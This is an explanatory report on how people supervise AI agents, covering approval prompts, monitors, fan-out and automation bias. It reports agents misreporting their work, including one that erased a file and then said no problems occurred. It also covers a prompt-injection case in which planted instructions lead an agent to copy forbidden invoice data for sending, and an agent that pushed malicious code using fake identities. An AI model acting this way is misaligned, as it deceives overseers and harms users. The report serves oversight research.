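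The assumed accuracy was also low, between 87.5% and 93% per step, based on the researchers' own runs of earlier agents. As agents become more reliable, saving time becomes a weaker reason for intermediate checks, and the main remaining reason is to prevent the harm an error could do in the meantime. The formula doesn't include that harm because it counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that some high-stakes actions always be checked, however accurate the agent is.

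The positions of the checks may not matter much when the steps are similar. In simulations of the three tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with checks placed at random. With the best number of random checks, the expected time was only slightly longer. An insurer without good data on each step could therefore start with evenly spaced checks and lose little time.

Like the simpler calculation, the model assumes that people recognise an error when they look at it, but participants failed to do so in five of the 40 trials in the first study. Two of those trials involved hotels, where it was debatable whether a slightly more expensive room in a better location was an error. In the other three, participants playing Overcooked could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it.

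### Why people reject plans more often than steps

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users to approve plans and individual actions. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests for individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks approving these requests has become a habit. A developer may face dozens or hundreds in a day, often in the middle of other work, and the company suspects that many people click without reading.

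The two percentages alone do not prove this. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would approve those too. Plans also give people more to disagree about, because there may be several reasonable ways to build a feature and only the user knows which one they want. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI, participants often edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started, and is a natural way to ask for a better one. So some of the 39% probably comes from users negotiating rather than finding mistakes.

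There is other evidence that people read permission requests carelessly. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands it had planted among ordinary ones. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the requests altogether. Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests by default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Still, carelessness probably explains a good part of the low rejection rate.

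A single step can also be hard to judge on its own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, warn that approval requests can be too frequent, be too technical or arrive after the meaningful decision. In the storm claim, the agent might decide at step 4 that the policy excludes water damage, then ask at step 25 for permission to send the letter. A clerk who approves a clear and polite letter has in effect approved the exclusion, perhaps without knowing there was a choice to make. The insurer would do better to have the clerk confirm the agent's reading of the policy at step 4.

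For this reason, approving a plan seems a better use of a person's attention than approving every step, provided that the plan sets out the decisions that matter. But plans can go out of date, for example if the agent discovers at step 12 that the claimant has a second policy. Magentic-UI's agent has to ask for approval again when it makes a new plan, so it can't replace the accepted plan without the user's knowledge. Some participants found this excessive when they had asked for the change themselves.

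Participants' views on approving individual actions depended on the stakes. Half of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Zhu and Cai point out that Magentic-UI's tests don't show whether supervision with many approvals stays effective over long periods or large volumes of work. An hour with a new tool is also too short for much approval fatigue to set in.

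### Watching and interrupting

Programmers tend to move towards live supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving every action to letting the agent run and watching for trouble. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad one.

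This is plausible, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people supervise. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for interruptions. In 32% of them, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they corrected the agent or supplied missing context in only about 3% of turns. The study doesn't show how many of the uninterrupted turns contained mistakes.

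The trend may have other causes. By default, Claude Code then asked for approval of each action, so some people may have changed the setting once they found it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic mentions the first two possibilities, and adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release.

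Agents can do some of the monitoring themselves by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. But if an agent misreads a policy and is confident in its reading, it has no reason to stop and ask.

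The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how live supervision can fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

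The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision, so the car's safety depended on a person who had little to do for most of the journey.

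The safety board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for not guarding against automation complacency, the drop in vigilance that comes with trusting a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

If the person stops paying attention, a task under step approval waits, but a task under live supervision continues. An insurance claim can go through while the clerk supervising it is asleep, and the record won't show that the clerk wasn't watching. Approving every claim without reading it is worse than either, because the claims go through with a signature. An organisation can make live supervision safer by having the system stop at intervals until the person responds, or raise an alert as soon as it becomes uncertain.

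Programmers' experience may not carry over to jobs where the supervisor rarely needs to act. An experienced Claude Code user interrupts about one turn in 11, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and the user is working on their own project. A test driver may go for hours without needing to act. Someone watching the insurer's payments, 98% of which are correct, is probably more like the test driver.

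### How many agents one person can supervise

If an agent can work for a while without help, its supervisor can use the time to look after others. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as a way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. A year later, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested this formula:

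fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making useful progress after an instruction. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot each time. If an agent works for 10 minutes between instructions and each instruction takes two minutes, one person can keep five agents working.

Another version of the formula appears in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level:

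fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time.

For an agent that stops work while the person deals with it, this gives six instead of five, because the count includes the agent the person is currently dealing with.

The spacing of checks largely determines the fan-out. In the storm claims, an agent that needs a 30-second check after every 20-second step has a fan-out of 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, so a clerk can't keep even one agent busy. With a check every six steps, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30, or 4. With a check only at the end, it is 600 ÷ 30, or 20.

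These figures leave out the time spent switching between agents. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do next and giving the instruction. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If switching between claims adds 30 seconds to each check, the fan-out falls from four to two.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. Groups of eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 moving at once. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and in mazes with fewer obstacles it was 9.1. They couldn't measure interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. It stayed about the same for all three types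 of robot, as the formula predicts if the controls are the same. The formula worked less well when people could barely keep one robot going.

Other estimates for robots are similar. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to 12 robots. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a system for supervising drones, used the formula to decide how many drones to give each pilot in a study. In preliminary tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Starting a drone after charging took five seconds of a pilot's attention, taking manual control took 38 and planning a new route took 51. About half of the interactions were starts, so these figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to 12.

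Developers seem to manage only a few coding agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once, and eight of them usually ran three. The researchers then built a tool that helps a developer divide up work and shows which agents are waiting for an answer, and tested it on 16 developers, who each did one set of tasks with the tool and one without. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tasks per minute.

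The tool did not significantly improve developers' sense of control or their reported success in redirecting the agents. The test also didn't require anyone to review the finished code, so the higher output came without the checks that a careful team would make before using it. Fan-out also leaves out checking, because it is the number of agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes that person would notice. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots never crashed, so their operators could safely ignore them for longer than they could real ones. A clerk with a fan-out of 20 has half a minute per finished storm claim to notice that the agent misread the policy at step 3.

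## The approval step and what the reviewer is shown

A clerk with half a minute to judge a storm claim depends heavily on what the screen shows, and so does a clerk approving a single payment. Suppose an insurer's AI agent proposes to pay a garage $800, and the insurer's rules require a person to review the payment. The system pauses, gathers evidence and shows it to the clerk, who approves or rejects the payment. If the clerk approves, the system should tie the approval to that exact payment, send the money and keep a record. If any of these steps fails, the clerk's careful review can be useless.

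### The proposal and the pause

An agent uses a tool by making a call with arguments, the details that determine what the tool does. For the garage payment, they include the amount, the payee and the bank account. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes software for running personal agents. The software stops the call just before the tool runs, saves the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's reason, and sends them to the user as a request for approval. It handles the agent's questions separately, since telling an agent which garage you meant is different from authorising it to pay.

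Sometimes an approval request never reaches a person. IMDA counts skipping a required approval among the unauthorised actions an agent might take, but the product itself can also skip it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. The researchers concluded that an automated reviewer had approved the draft, and they found no way to turn off automated review short of blocking the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked.

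While a request is pending, the agent can stop or work on something else. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets the agent continue with other tasks so that one slow approver doesn't hold up everything. This suits the insurer's separate payments better than its storm claims, where the agent might take several more steps that depend on one the clerk then rejects.

The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) waits for explicit approval, but an organisation can configure it to approve automatically. A time limit that ends in approval has much the same effect whenever the clerk is busy. If the clerk reviews only 160 of the day's 200 riskier payments and the other 40 are paid automatically, three or four of those 40 will be wrong, at a cost of about $2,900. The loss would be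 about $1,200 if the clerk reviewed them. If the 40 requests expire unpaid instead, the insurer loses nothing to wrong payments, but about 36 people with valid claims have to wait. For payments, delay is usually better than automatic approval, provided that somebody handles the expired requests the next morning.

### Evidence written by the agent

The easiest way to assemble evidence is to have the agent write a summary. The clerk then relies on an account written by the system they are supposed to check.

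Such accounts are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. The models could have read every file, but in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read them all.

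These were reports on long reviews, and a summary of one $800 payment has fewer details to omit. But "I checked the claim file" is the same kind of statement, and the clerk can't verify it from the summary alone. Users also run into this problem in ordinary work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of user reports of agent failures, counted 679 in which an agent misdescribed its own actions, or 10.3% of the total. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

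A summary can mislead even when every action it reports is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that claim a broader outcome than their actions support. One agent ran a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, and cut its output to a line giving the number of files checked and the time taken. That line doesn't show whether the linter found any mistakes. Similarly, the clerk might take "invoice checked" to mean that the agent compared the invoice with earlier payments, when the agent only opened it.

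The facts on the screen should therefore come from the tool call and the insurer's own records. The agent's explanation may still help the clerk understand the proposal, but the screen should label it as the agent's.

### Tying the approval to one action

If the clerk rejects the payment, it helps to give a reason. The software in *Agent-First Tool API* passes the approver's reason back to the agent, which might then correct the amount instead of proposing the same payment again. An approval also needs a limit. Some agents let the user choose "always", "once" or "never", and "always" can be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't withdraw its permission to read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them.

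Even a "once" approval can authorise the wrong action if the arguments change afterwards. The clerk might approve a payment of $800 to one bank account, and the agent might then send it to another. European law addresses a similar problem in online payments. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires the bank or other payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, so it can't be used for a different payment. For a batch, the authentication must be specific to the total and to the payees. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has answered a question about how this can work when one file may contain thousands of account numbers.

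Agent software can do the same by saving the complete call when it pauses and running only the saved version. *Agent-First Tool API* describes this method, but its use is far from universal. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined software that developers use to run agents. In four of the eight cases they could measure, the action that ran could differ from the one approved. None of the software appeared to keep an approval record that an outsider could verify.

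Tying the approval to exact arguments ensures that the clerk's decision applies to the right payment, but the clerk may still approve it without reading. The facts can also change. If a colleague pays the same garage while the request is waiting, the arguments are still as approved, but the payment is now a duplicate. The system should check for duplicates again just before it sends the money.

The record should include what the clerk saw as well as what the clerk approved. Otherwise, the insurer can't tell whether a wrong payment went out because the clerk overlooked a warning or because the screen never showed one. The record should also distinguish an approval from a request that timed out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people cared about whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, whether an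 action matched their wishes, and whether it could be undone.

### How a permitted step completes a forbidden task

An approval prompt can be exact and truthful and still leave out the fact that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. During the task, the agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

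The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending this file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. An approval prompt that describes only the next action doesn't include that information. The agent could make the same request by mistake, so the problem isn't limited to attacks.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and adds a sentence about the combined effect of the earlier steps and the next one. In the invoice example, that sentence begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind each statement.

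The statements come from a separate monitor, which records the agent's tool calls and does not rely on the agent's own description of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to everything the agent used to make it, and to the sources of that material. Renaming report.csv would not break its link to the raw invoices. The permitted totals also come from those invoices, so the monitor also has to check how the agent turned the invoices into the file.

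### Does a better display lead to better decisions?

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each participant used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all. The log and the consequence display contained the same facts, which the log listed in chronological order.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
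|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log, with the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing participants the exact arguments cut unsafe approvals by nearly 12 percentage points and added only about seven seconds, so it is a practical first step for any organisation that still uses plain prompts.

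The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the consequence display and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the display reduced approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each version, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, participants approved seven of 30 requests with either version, though an improvement would be most welcome in these cases.

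Reviewers approved fewer legitimate requests as the displays became more detailed, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals may reflect greater suspicion of all requests. Such suspicion matters more when errors are rare. If the study's rates applied to the insurer's 1,000 daily payments, replacing the plain prompt with the consequence display would stop about six more of the 20 wrong payments, saving roughly $4,900. It would also stop about 57 more correct payments and take nearly five more hours of clerks' time. At $20 for each correct payment stopped and $1 a minute for the clerks, that would cost about $1,400, so the change would still be worthwhile. But the clerks would see a bad request only once in 50, and may well behave differently from the study's participants, for whom half the requests were bad.

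*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies that give less reason for optimism. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent described earlier. Participants mostly judged whether an agent's answer was correct rather than whether to allow an action, but they faced a similar problem of finding an error in a long record.

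With Magentic-UI's existing display, people missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Some participants also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting.

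The researchers next tried three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

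The final interface linked the checklist to the detailed record. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from accepting more correct answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

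In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The source of the statements may explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that was independent of the agent, and its statements in the user study were correct. The Microsoft researchers wrote their checklist by hand but based it on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Displaying an unreliable account tidily could easily make people more confident without making them more accurate.

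A real monitor would also make mistakes. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence on six. When parts of the event record were missing, it found 64% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. The researchers suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries, which would be a more useful next experiment than another comparison of correct ones.

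### Commands and their effects

Approval prompts for coding agents usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and security flaws as well as actual losses. Some agents had wiped whole drives. In 31 reports, one cause was that the user had approved an uninformative prompt. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Tying the approval to the exact command wouldn't help, since the user can't tell from the command what it will do.

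Those 31 reports are about 11% of the total. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because of approval fatigue. A clearer prompt can't help users who have turned prompts off, though fewer, better prompts might have persuaded some of them to leave prompts on. We can't tell from these reports how often prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt works.

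The agents were little help in discovering the damage. In 68% of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a staged version of the files. The user then sees which files the agent has actually changed, deleted or renamed, rather than having to guess what a command will do, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the staged changes undid the damage themselves in eight and left the other three for the user to reject. Staging works only for changes that the system can hold back. If the agent reads a password, rejecting the changes can't undo that, so the system still has to ask before allowing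 access. The insurer could similarly have the agent prepare the evening's payment file, then show it to the clerk before the bank receives it.

### What the prompt should contain

Singapore's framework advises organisations to keep approval requests "contextual and digestible", as Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* reports. These aims conflict because context takes time to read. The studies suggest short requests that include the few facts that could change the decision. For the $800 payment, the request might look like this.

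| Part of the prompt | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | Pay for covered repairs, and never pay twice for the same repair |
| Exact action | Send $800 to Hill Road Garage, to the account ending 4417 |
| Consequence, given earlier steps | This would be the second $800 payment to this garage for this car in nine days |
| Whether the insurer can undo it | Not after the bank receives the file at 5 p.m. |
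| Missing evidence | The claim file has no photograph of the second repair |
| Agent's explanation, labelled as such | "Invoice matches the approved estimate" |

Every line except the last should come from the insurer's records or the payment call, with a link to the source. The line about the earlier payment gives the clerk a reason to look, but it appears only if the system compares payments on the same claim. Deciding which comparisons to make is probably harder than designing the screen.

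Even with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Neither that study nor the Microsoft ones tested people who review hundreds of requests a day and rarely see a bad one. An insurer that adopts a prompt like this one can reasonably hope its clerks will catch more than 60% of wrong payments, but it shouldn't use a higher figure in its calculations until it has measured one.

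## How well people catch errors, and how to test it

The insurer's 60% catch rate is an invented figure, and a real one could be far lower. In a study by Anthropic, paid testers stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a system's wrong suggestion, or not to look for problems when the system flags none. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, found experimental evidence of both. In one experiment it describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may therefore be a general habit of deferring to advice when unsure.

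Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to shift toward the first answer they see. A clerk looking at a photograph of a dented door might estimate the repair at $500, but if the clerk has already read "pay $800", then $800 may seem about right. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. An ordinary approval step shows the proposal first, which makes anchoring more likely.

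Rare errors are hard to catch partly because reviewers stop expecting them. A clerk who has found nothing wrong for an hour may want stronger evidence before stopping the next payment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that if AI sorts scans so that one reading list has an unusually high share of cancers, radiologists' threshold for suspicion may shift without their noticing. Similarly, sending the insurer's clerk only the 200 riskier payments raises the share of wrong ones from 2% to 9.2%, which might make the clerk more alert as well as saving time.

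Approval fatigue also leads people to turn requests off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and 48% of active users had rules so broad that they allowed practically any command. The share with such broad rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these users may have written the rules just to work faster, but none of them will get a chance to reject a dangerous command that their rules allow.

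Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In her 1983 article "Ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. A clerk who no longer assesses claims may gradually lose the sense of what a repair should cost, which they need to notice a wrong payment.

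The best direct evidence Sánchez found for this comes from 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who performed colonoscopies with and without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The fall is large, but the study simply compared two periods, and the patients may have differed, particularly if the doctors tended to use AI in the cases that looked most likely to need it. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts.

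### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. As they worked, the agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

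Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated check that Anthropic tried on the same commands refused 89% of them. Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more other requests. With this many testers, the margin of error on the overall figure is only about two percentage points either way, so the more serious doubts concern the study's design.

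The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own files were at risk. Such a developer would also know the project well enough to recognise, say, the name of its live database. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to spot than a subtly wrong one.

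Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study's average reveals little about individuals. The result could mean that one tester in seven read every request, or that every tester read about one request in seven. An employer would have reason to choose reviewers differently in the first case and to change the job in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people. Testers who had completed 50 requests may have been quick and careless from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall.

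Anthropic was also testing its own product. An outside company recorded the answers, which removes one source of bias, but Anthropic still chose the task and commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Without that rate, it is hard to distinguish a tester who reads the commands from one who refuses them at random.

The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how the insurer's clerks would do, but it is low enough to be worth trying in the calculation. Reviewing all 1,000 payments would cost $2,000 a day. It would save $2,176 if clerks caught 13.6% of wrong payments, but only $800 if they caught 5%. Reviewing just the 200 riskier payments would cost $400 and save about $2,000 at the higher rate and $736 at the lower one, so even very poor reviewers would save more than they cost if they checked only the payments most likely to be wrong.

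### Professionals who receive bad advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 decisions about which of two applicants to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well at the addition or repaid more.

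One group decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed the two systems equally. People who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality.

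Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, although it looks like automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So the discriminatory system changed the overall pattern of decisions even though people gave its advice little weight. A supervisor watching any one of these professionals would probably have seen someone who often disagreed with the AI, and might have concluded that the oversight was working.

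The participants also had a financial reason not to correct the discrimination. The generic AI predicted applicants' results more accurately than the fair AI, at about 91% compared with 85%, and the professionals' pay depended on those results. In later interviews with 13 participants, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment therefore shows what to expect from overseers who get a warning and no other support. It is weaker evidence about people whose employer asks them to prevent discrimination and pays them accordingly.

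Radiologists have followed bad advice much more closely. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
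|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The effect of the high error rate is hard to predict, but frequent mistakes can teach readers that the system is unreliable, so a rare mistake by a trusted system could be even harder to catch.

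In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings did not affect how often very experienced readers rated a scan as normal. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, these readers rated the scan as normal in 63% of readings, the same as without AI. For inexperienced readers, the rate was 23% with the AI and 63% without it. Each group had only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

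A missing warning may do more harm than a false one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. For healthy cases the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21%. One possible reason is that readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but have nothing to show them where to look on an unmarked scan. Having seen the cases before might explain the readers' improvement on healthy cases, but is unlikely to have made them miss more cancers.

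The insurer faces a similar risk if its screen highlights suspicious payments. A clerk who learns to rely on the highlights may check the other payments less carefully than they would without any highlighting.

### Where people and AI do well together

In routine use, AI support can make people considerably better at spotting abnormalities. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by the usual two readers. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, with no more false alarms and 44% less reading to do. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy with 685 patients, AI support raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. RSNA (2025), the North American radiologists' society, reported that AI improved cancer detection in an eye-tracking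 study and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas.

These results are consistent with the experiments with wrong advice, because a system that is usually right can improve a doctor's results overall while making the doctor worse on the cases it gets wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback would help overall unless the AI was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The 4.8-point fall matters more to an organisation that uses human review specifically to catch the AI's errors.

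People sometimes catch serious errors under pressure, too. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, reports that child welfare experts in the UK have corrected wrong advice from an algorithm and that drivers have successfully taken over from self-driving cars. These cases show that oversight can work, but we would also need the number of failures to know how often it does.

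Sánchez suggests that AI support helps most when a person can check its output quickly. A radiologist can look at a marked area of a scan in seconds, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little, so Sánchez's suggestion remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the insurer's clerk will do better with "this may duplicate payment 4417" than with "the policy covers this repair".

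### What the meta-analyses measure

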